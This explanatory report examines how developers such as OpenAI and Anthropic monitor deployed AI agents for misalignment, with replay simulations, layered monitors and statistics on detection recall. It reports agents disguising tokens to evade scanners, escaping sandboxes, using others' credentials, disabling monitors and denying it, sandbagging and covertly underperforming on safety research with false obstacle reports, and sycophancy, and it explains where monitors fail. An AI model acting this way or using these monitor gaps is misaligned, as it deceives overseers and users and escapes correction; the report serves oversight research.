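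Finding a fault once did not make it easy to predict how often it would occur. The researchers expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies but found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

Rare failures are a more basic problem. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The developer could sample more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, but it would need some idea of which ones those are.

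Replayed conversations have an important advantage over ordinary tests because models have trouble recognizing them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its work, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It identified almost every conventional test. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is therefore more likely to misbehave in a replay than in an ordinary test. Replays don't help if the model also conceals its intentions in real use.

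### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step often depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to some online services.

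With all this information, a GPT-5.4 model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the model chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI used deployment simulation again for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates were low. In one case, which resembles the calendar example, a user asked the agent to keep a remote job running. When the job could not read its files, the agent found stored access credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

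Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was 0.00251, or about 1 in 400 of the coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. Even this low rate would produce about 25 cases a day if staff gave the agent 10,000 tasks daily. As with other findings from internal use, the rate may differ for customers.

The simulation is a search for model-initiated misbehavior in the strict sense, because the graders look for actions that the user did not request. But it tests replayed work, so it cannot stop an agent that is acting now. A lower count for the next model would not necessarily mean less misbehavior, since METR (2026) warns that a model could also score better by learning to evade detection.

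### Faults that users like

Searching chats for unhappy users will miss faults that users like. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it made the model more sycophantic, meaning too inclined to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

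User feedback had helped cause the problem. ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI consulted users again through an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small group and compared their behavior and ratings with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

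The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Monitoring after release thus helped end the problem quickly. But the same kinds of signals had not stopped the release, and OpenAI does not say which ones led it to reverse course. A less obvious form of sycophancy might not have prompted a reversal.

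Later work at Anthropic shows how a developer can search for harm that users don't resent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the model's judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values.

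The researchers used Anthropic's Clio tool. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate of severe distortion at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

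In some of the severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated everyday events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' theories grew more elaborate. In other severe cases, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so rating a moderate case "severe" would count as a close match. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If Claude wrongly rated even a tenth of that number as severe, these errors would make up more than half of the reported severe cases. The first screen also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the reported rates too low.

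In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than usual. Approval was lower than usual when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or scripts. But users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favorably. A developer that relied on ratings would probably miss these users, and one that trained on the ratings could make the problem worse.

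Anthropic does not hold Claude solely responsible, because many users asked it to make their decisions and seldom objected to the answers. These cases are hard to classify as misuse, because the users meant no harm, or as model-initiated misbehavior, because Claude was giving them what they asked for. They show that a developer can find faults in friendly conversations if it defines those faults in advance. Sheahan's judges can work without such a definition, but they need some sign of dissatisfaction to guide them.

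### Harm outside the conversation

A judge that reads only a conversation has to rely on what the user says about later events. In the spreadsheet case, the judge could identify the error only because the user came back to complain. If the user had given up on ChatGPT instead, the record would have shown only a request and some plausible code. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, but they consider their estimates of such harm a lower bound because people may regret following Claude's advice without telling Claude, or may never realize that it misled them.

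These studies also leave out much of the traffic in which agents do consequential work, so they don't give a failure rate for agents at a bank or a hospital, for example. Sharma and colleagues covered only consumer chats. Williams and colleagues' main forecasts excluded business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. Their experiment with coding agents used employees' sessions.

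Outside researchers have access to even less data, but they do have some. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough to distinguish common faults in chats from rare ones, but the researchers have not tested it for agents. In a pilot program, Anthropic ran studies for Stanford, Oxford and METR on about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the pilot again included no business or API customers.

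Better access to chats would still not reveal every harm, because the person harmed may not be part of the conversation. In the calendar example, the colleague whose password the model used never talks to the model, so her reaction cannot appear in the chat.

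## What do monitors built to watch agents for misalignment catch?

Monitors built to watch agents have mostly caught agents that broke a restriction to finish a task and left clear signs in their reasoning or commands. They have done worse with subtler misconduct, and in one case they missed a model that quietly did poor work. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has described its system in several posts since March 2026. The system mainly watches OpenAI's own agents, so its relevance to customers depends on which of the customers' agents it covers.

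### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time, to review each session after it ended. It had access to everything the agent had read and done, including the chain of thought and tool calls, so it could compare the employee's request with the agent's actions. It rated problems by severity and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

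OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or locally run setups. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, and OpenAI has since changed the system. Coverage figures therefore need independent checks as much as detection rates do.

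By the March announcement, the monitor had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking misbehavior. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been genuine, they would have been at most about 1 in 10,000 trajectories.

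Some agents disguised commands to get past monitoring or used other copies of the model to get around a restriction. Others tried to upload files to the public internet or manipulate the user. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions that blocked the user's goal, especially if the request unintentionally encouraged this. OpenAI found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging, and no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

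The absence of top-level alerts depends partly on how OpenAI defines that level. An agent that disguises a command to get past a monitor is hiding something, even if its only aim is to finish the task, but OpenAI's highest level requires something more organized. Another company might put some of the same sessions in its own top category, and the two companies' counts would then not be comparable.

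The monitor is also better at detecting conduct than at explaining it. In one session, an automated process sent a model hundreds of requests for the time, and the model eventually began answering with commands that could have done damage if the process had run them. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. It could also be read as an attempt to make the requests stop. The monitor would flag the session either way, but the people who train the model would need to know which explanation was right.

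OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported through internal channels. The monitor had flagged every reported case and found others that nobody had reported, so it clearly improves on waiting for complaints. But the comparison is a weak test of what the monitor misses, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose the traffic contains 200 conspicuous cases and 200 subtle ones, and the monitor flags all the conspicuous cases and none of the subtle ones. If employees report 20 cases, all conspicuous, the monitor will have flagged every reported case while missing half of the misbehavior.

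### From single actions to whole trajectories

Reviewing sessions after they end works best when the sessions are short, because an agent that works for days could do a lot of damage before a monitor reads its log. In July 2026, OpenAI described its experience with a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and a limited number of staff had begun to use it.

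Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier in their sandbox, the closed environment that contains an agent. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one evaluation, it took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its results publicly.

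OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the method and built on it. The disclosure did little harm in this case and may have helped the contest. If the agent had instead published a customer's confidential data, closing the page would not have undone the disclosure either.

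Many controls on agents judge one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. In another case, the new model was trying to get at other systems' private solutions to its problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then disguised the token, and said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Someone who examined each later command separately might have found nothing wrong, but the full sequence showed the model deliberately working around a block.

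OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this during long tasks. The main addition was a monitor that follows the agent's trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then reviews what the agent has done and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

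The user usually knows what the agent was allowed to do, but also wants the task finished. In the earlier calendar example, an office worker in a hurry might decide that using a colleague's password was fine, and nobody would ask the colleague.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions the new safeguards missed as low severity. The comparison isn't exact, because the model doesn't always act the same way in the same situation.

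One of the missed cases also shows that severity is hard to judge. The model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, then began exploring other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. It failed to get into those, so it did no harm there. The rating is reasonable if severity depends on the damage done, but the same attempt might have been serious if the model had found a working password.

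OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It has continued to adjust the monitor, which at first interrupted users too often. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, warns that a developer that fixes one observed problem after another is building up to a much worse failure. This objection is strongest against tests built from known incidents, since a model could pass them all and still fail in a new way. It applies less to the memory training, which addresses a cause that could produce many different failures.

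### Four layers of review

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described a larger system with four layers of review, numbered 0 to 3. The first layers use little computing power and check a lot of activity. The later ones use more and check only what the earlier ones pass on. Suppose an agent in an internal evaluation logs in to a server with a password nobody gave it.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, reports an internal pattern that accompanies cheating on tasks and describes probes that detect it in real time. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its own probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also forwards the random 5% of unflagged activity mentioned earlier.

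In Layer 1, a language model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In the example, it would detect that the agent had used a password without permission. The model has the same context that the agent had when it acted, including the agent's instructions.

Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check the purpose of the evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment. It might discover that the evaluation's designers planted the password to see whether the agent would use it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying even if it poses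 no immediate danger.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations. It compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information about past incidents, and alerts a person if necessary. The comparison is useful because agents can falsify transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

Each layer removes false alarms but can also discard real cases. Suppose there are 100 bad sessions among about a million harmless ones, and each of the first three layers catches 90% of the bad sessions that reach it. Suppose also that the probes flag 10% of harmless sessions, the reviewer wrongly forwards 1% of the harmless sessions it reads, and the investigator wrongly forwards 2%.

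| Stage | Bad sessions remaining | Harmless sessions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| After the probes and the 5% sample | 90.5 | 145,000 |
| After the reviewing model | about 81 | 1,450 |
| After the investigating agent | about 73 | 29 |

Staff would receive about 102 alerts, 73 of them real. The single monitor in the first section's example produced 10,089 flags, but it caught 90% of the real cases, compared with 73% for the layers. These rates are invented. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the real system.

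OpenAI avoids some of this loss where it considers the risk greatest. It sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its employees' use of Codex straight to the reviewing model, without using the probes first. The reviewing model checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would help with agents that work for a long time without a break.

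The system now covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says this closes the gap in coverage that left the July evaluations without misalignment monitors.

Human responders cover some of this activity better than the rest. When OpenAI has paging switched on, a high-priority security alert usually reaches its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for the most advanced training runs. For other work it pages them only during working hours, and it has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. An agent could therefore misbehave on a Friday night and trigger an immediate alert that nobody sees until Monday, though certain critical alerts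 pause the work automatically.

### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the strengthened system on recordings of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to stop the agents, though responders had let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

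Detecting a known incident in a replay is weaker evidence than detecting one live because the developer already knows what to look for. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after studying this attack, so it could include the relevant warning signs. Repeatedly adjusting a monitor and checking it against the same recording can weaken the evidence further, even if the team doesn't mean to tune the monitor to that recording. If a team tried 20 versions, and each had an independent 10% chance of flagging the recording early, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did.

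The 30-minute figure also doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have caught the agents even sooner, but responders could not have used it. A fairer test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on ordinary traffic and on incidents its designers had never seen.

OpenAI's "auditor agents" are a possible source of such incidents. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and they change the task and try again after each response. OpenAI reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data. The company can use these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect the behavior. This would be a stronger test than replaying the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI did not tune the monitors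 on the same cases.

The monitors have also detected at least one important incident in real time. In September 2026, a model in a training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

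The September case is much better evidence than the replay because nobody had chosen it in advance, the alert reached a person, and OpenAI acted on it. In May, agents had exchanged forbidden messages for about two weeks before staff noticed, so the September case suggests that OpenAI had greatly shortened the delay in noticing at least one kind of misbehavior.

However, one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Unauthorized internet access was one of the main problems in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI had good reason to look for it. The escape also happened in training, where the company's paging is most complete. Detecting an agent that quietly copies the wrong customer's file during office work would be a harder test.

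### Which customers' agents the system covers

The headings of *Managing frontier AI risk* give OpenAI's aims as to "closely monitor behavior" in internal deployment and to "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale" in external deployment. Its misalignment monitoring is correspondingly narrower for customers than for staff. According to Diario TI, the customer monitoring covers tool use by models that exceed the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra is one such model. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to meet the threshold too, so the same rule should cover them.

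The monitor checks API requests that involve tools when they are made through the Responses function, but not when they are made through Chat Completions, another way for customers' software to use a model. OpenAI's September safety overview announced misalignment monitoring for all customer use of Astra that involves tools, so the monitor's coverage appears narrower than announced.

| Use of OpenAI's models | Misalignment monitoring | What can follow an alert |
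|---|---|---|
| Training, evaluations and internal tool use, for models at least as capable as Astra | All | Human review, paging where switched on, and some automatic pauses |
| Employees' use of Codex | All | Investigation, without paging |
| Customers' tool use through Responses, for models past the Critical cyber threshold | Yes, within any zero data retention terms | A pause where the product supports it, and alerts to the customer |
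| The same models through Chat Completions | No | None from this system |
| Customers' use of models below the threshold | No | None from this system |

Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example, whose agent used a colleague's password to get his tests to pass, had used Astra through Responses. The monitor might have paused the agent and shown him what it had done. If he had chosen a less capable model or connected through Chat Completions, this system would not have checked the session. The threshold is also an odd way to decide whom to protect from this kind of failure, because it is based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model with little of that ability can still use a password without permission.

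Even for covered customers, the safeguards differ from those for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI doesn't routinely send customers' flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can similarly send cases to customers' security incident management software, according to Help Net Security. The monitor may also have less context under zero data retention. OpenAI's investigators can check an internal agent's account of what it did against the company's network logs, but the equivalent logs for a customer's agent may exist only on the customer's systems.

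OpenAI's internal results therefore apply only in part to the customer version. They show that a capable model with the right records can recognize many kinds of unauthorized conduct, and there is no obvious reason it would lose this ability when the agent belongs to a customer. The internal response times apply much less well, because they depend on OpenAI's own staff and records. Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit reports a case that the customer version has caught.

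OpenAI warns that changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models, and that blocking actions limits what it can learn about how a model would otherwise behave. Few incidents among customers could mean that the model behaves well, that another safeguard blocked its misbehavior first, or that customers rarely give it a chance to misbehave.

### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's work compares

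Anthropic also monitors its own agents but has relied more on sampling. For some internal traffic, its monitor reviewed only 0.2% of sessions, so if ten sessions were bad, the chance that it reviewed any of them was about 2%. OpenAI's coverage of Codex avoids this problem if it is as complete as the company intends.

Anthropic has been more specific about detection rates for one of its misuse monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

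On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall for all harmful conversations, because both could miss the same case. Outsiders still learn more from these figures than they would from a general assurance. In practice, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

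We can learn little about misalignment from these results. In the calendar case, Claude could honestly answer that the user had made no harmful request. Developers could instead ask the model whether it had exceeded its own permissions, but they would then be relying on the model under suspicion to report itself.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan to treat the model as an untrusted insider, which is close to what OpenAI now does with its own agents. Theirs is a research plan, though, so it includes no detections to compare with OpenAI's.

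### The risk of teaching models to hide

OpenAI has found that lowering a model's reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct can teach the model to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning and carry on with it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training data, as NDTV Profit explains. The monitors run separately from the training process, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

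This policy protects the monitors, but OpenAI gives up a direct way to discourage the behavior it has detected and has to correct the model by other means. The policy also doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning will remain informative. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

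Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal system for flagging misbehavior and turned off some of its alerts during two coding tasks.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) introduced a formal process for publishing such cases, along with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. The cases were selected, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs.

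### Poor work that the monitors missed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported misbehavior that its researchers noticed before its monitors did. While working on safety and alignment research, GPT-6 Astra sometimes added unnecessary preliminary steps or abandoned solutions that worked. It also reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the monitors did not flag this as misalignment in most sessions. The chain of thought sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but usually no clear decision to do poor work.

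OpenAI then tested whether the subject of the research made a difference by giving Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this behavior.

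The cause is uncertain. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, also quoted by thezvi, knows of no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. This is a reasonable explanation because safety research often involves asking models to deceive or misbehave. Even so, the researchers received worse work without an honest reason, and the effect on their research would be the same whatever the cause.

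A monitor that reads one session at a time is poorly suited to finding such a pattern. Astra failed most of the scored items under both descriptions, so a single failure is almost no evidence of a gap. Reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 16% one takes about 490 scored items under each description, by a standard statistical calculation, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. OpenAI could detect the gap because it had built matched tasks, whereas ordinary traffic seldom contains the same task under two descriptions.

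The false reports of obstacles should be easier to catch, because OpenAI's investigating agent can run code and so could in some cases check whether an obstacle exists. But it investigates only sessions that the reviewing model has already flagged, and that model has little reason to flag a report of a technical problem when nothing in the reasoning is suspicious.

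## What does a lack of alerts show about hidden misalignment?

A lack of alerts is good evidence against misbehavior that the monitor usually catches, but weak evidence against a model that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the monitor's recall, which is the share of real cases it flags. In OpenAI's tests, recall ranged from 100% for one kind of misconduct to almost zero for another.

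### How many bad sessions a silent record allows

Suppose a developer monitors N sessions and confirms no case of misbehavior by the model. Let p be the true share of bad sessions and s the monitor's recall. Each session then has a probability of p × s of being bad and raising an alert, so the probability of a silent record is:

P(no alerts) = (1 − p × s)^N ≈ e^(−N × p × s)

A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad sessions is:

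p ≤ 3 ÷ (N × s)

For 10 million sessions without an alert, the bound works out as follows:

| Recall | Highest rate of bad sessions | Bad sessions expected at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | about 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | about 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | about 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | about 300 |

The last column is 3 ÷ s, so it doesn't depend on how much traffic the developer watches. Ten times as many sessions without an alert would cut the possible rate of bad sessions to a tenth but leave the possible number unchanged. Only better recall reduces that number. The rate matters for everyday faults, but the number matters more for misconduct that could be disastrous even once.

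Recall here has to mean the share of all bad sessions that become confirmed cases. A monitor that recognizes 90% of the bad sessions it reads, but reads only 0.2% of the traffic, as Anthropic's did for some internal use, has an effective recall of 0.18%. If it raised no alerts, about 1,700 bad sessions could still have occurred. Recall falls further when reviewers dismiss correct alerts. Full coverage is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

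### Why the bound can fail

The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that recall is the same for every bad session. Copies of one model tend to act alike in similar situations, which weakens the first assumption. If 10 million sessions contain only 10,000 distinct situations, and the model and monitor respond the same way each time a situation recurs, the developer has only 10,000 independent observations. At 50% recall, the bound then rises from 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 1,700.

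A monitor's recall can vary even when the model hides nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for some customers' requests, the misalignment monitor has no lasting identifier to link one request to the next. The monitor can still check each request, but it will be worse at noticing misconduct visible only across the whole sequence.

A model that chooses when to misbehave violates the second assumption. Suppose a monitor catches every bad session in half of all situations and none in the other half. Tests that cover both halves equally would put its recall at 50%, so the developer would conclude that 10 million sessions without alerts contain at most about 6 bad ones. But if a model could identify the situations where the monitor fails and misbehaved only in those, recall for that model would be zero, and the formula would give no upper limit, however many sessions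 the developer had monitored. If the model guessed wrong 2% of the time, recall would be 2% and the limit would be about 150 bad sessions.

An agent's misbehavior can also prevent alerts, so that anyone judging by alerts would think the system was running well. In the two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the company's monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that in one case the monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received the alerts. In the other, Astra removed a monitor and then denied it when the user asked. OpenAI has also seen several agents start new deployments with monitoring turned off.

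The bound describes only conditions that have already occurred. A model that is waiting for wider access may have behaved well in every session so far. The estimate of zero bad sessions would then be correct, but it would poorly predict how the model behaves once it has that access.

### How far silence should change a belief

The bound concerns how often a model misbehaves, but a developer may care more about whether the model has a hidden disposition at all. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence should change that belief. Let q be the probability that a misaligned model would have raised no alerts, and assume that an aligned model never causes a confirmed one. Then:

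P(misaligned | no alerts) = (prior × q) ÷ (prior × q + 1 − prior)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. If such a model would trigger no alerts 90% of the time, a lack of alerts lowers this estimate to about 18%. If it would trigger none only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2.4%. The 20% is illustrative, not measured. People with different priors will continue to disagree. In the 90% case, someone who started at 50% would still be at 47%, while someone who started at 2% would be at 1.8%.

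A model that had a reason to wait in January probably has the same reason in February, so the rule shouldn't be applied again for every quiet month as if the months were independent. Doing so with q at 90% each month would reduce the 20% to under 7% after a year of silence. Suppose instead that half of all secretly misaligned models would never act while monitored, and the other half have an 80% chance of staying silent in any month. The first month's q is still 90%, but after a year of silence the probability of misalignment is about 12%. It can never fall below 11%, because more silence does nothing to rule out the models that would never act while monitored.

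People disagree about what a lack of alerts shows largely because they disagree about q, the probability that a misaligned model would trigger none. q is low for a clumsy model that would soon trigger an alert, and high for a model that is good at recognizing when it can misbehave without being caught, or whose misconduct the monitor can't see.

### What developers know about recall

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitors miss in open-ended traffic. Its monitor for coding agents flagged everything employees had reported, but we can infer little from that about how many cases are missed.

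Known incidents can also test a monitor's recall. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two successful detections, one in a replay of the Hugging Face attack and one live, of a model that had reached the internet in September. If a monitor catches all n randomly drawn cases, the 95% lower bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n). This is only 22% for two cases and 74% for ten. Even 22% is generous here, because OpenAI already knew about the replayed attack.

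Staged misconduct gives more reliable detection rates because the researchers know what the model did. OpenAI's system card describes several tests in which the company instructed Astra to misbehave, then removed the instruction from the record shown to a monitor. When Astra attacked a planted target during a hacking exercise, a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. In a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, a similar monitor built for that setting missed almost no sabotage. The company's production system did less well because it sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

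Results for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were far worse. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of this from either model. On coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and 2.1% when the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection. At that 2.1% detection rate, about 140 bad sessions could take place without a single alert. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

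These tests measured what Astra could do when told to, so they don't show that it sandbags by choice. They do show that a developer can't put one recall figure into the formula and apply the result to all kinds of misalignment. A lack of alerts could be strong evidence against open attacks but almost worthless against deliberately poor work. OpenAI later found that Astra did worse on safety research and that the monitors mostly failed to flag it, which suggests that their weakness is not confined to staged tests.

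Researchers outside the large developers have examined whether a monitor can learn to detect scheming without real examples. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them involving covert misconduct. They used these records to choose instructions for their monitors, then tested the monitors on 7,500 sessions in which agents used real software in closed environments. The monitors could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

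The best monitors from a simple search scored 0.853 and 0.866. This score is the average recall as the permitted false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 20%, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The result is encouraging because it means developers need not wait for real scheming before they build a monitor to detect it. But because real cases are rare in live traffic, a monitor used there would have to keep its false-alarm rate near the bottom of that range, where recall is lower than the average.

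More elaborate tuning mostly failed to improve the score. A monitor tuned on 1,000 sessions from the same environments as the test reached only 0.81, so unrealistic training examples can't fully explain the ceiling. Storf and colleagues also assigned the misconduct themselves, deliberately made it egregious, and excluded the roughly 49% of attempts in which the agent failed to carry it out. Their figures therefore describe recall for clear, completed misconduct. They warn that missed cases could create unwarranted confidence in an unsafe system.

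### Monitors that share the model's faults

OpenAI uses its own models to monitor its own models, so an agent and its monitor may have the same blind spots. If both had learned the same mistaken idea of what users permit, the monitor would approve what the agent did. Worse, the monitor could recognize the misconduct and not report it.

OpenAI replies that it also uses different and older models to review sessions. It considers its most capable models the best main monitors at present because most of the misbehavior it sees comes from an excessive drive to complete the task. This argument is reasonable for now, since a monitor's task is to find misconduct, and a monitor with the same drive would be more likely to report too much than too little.

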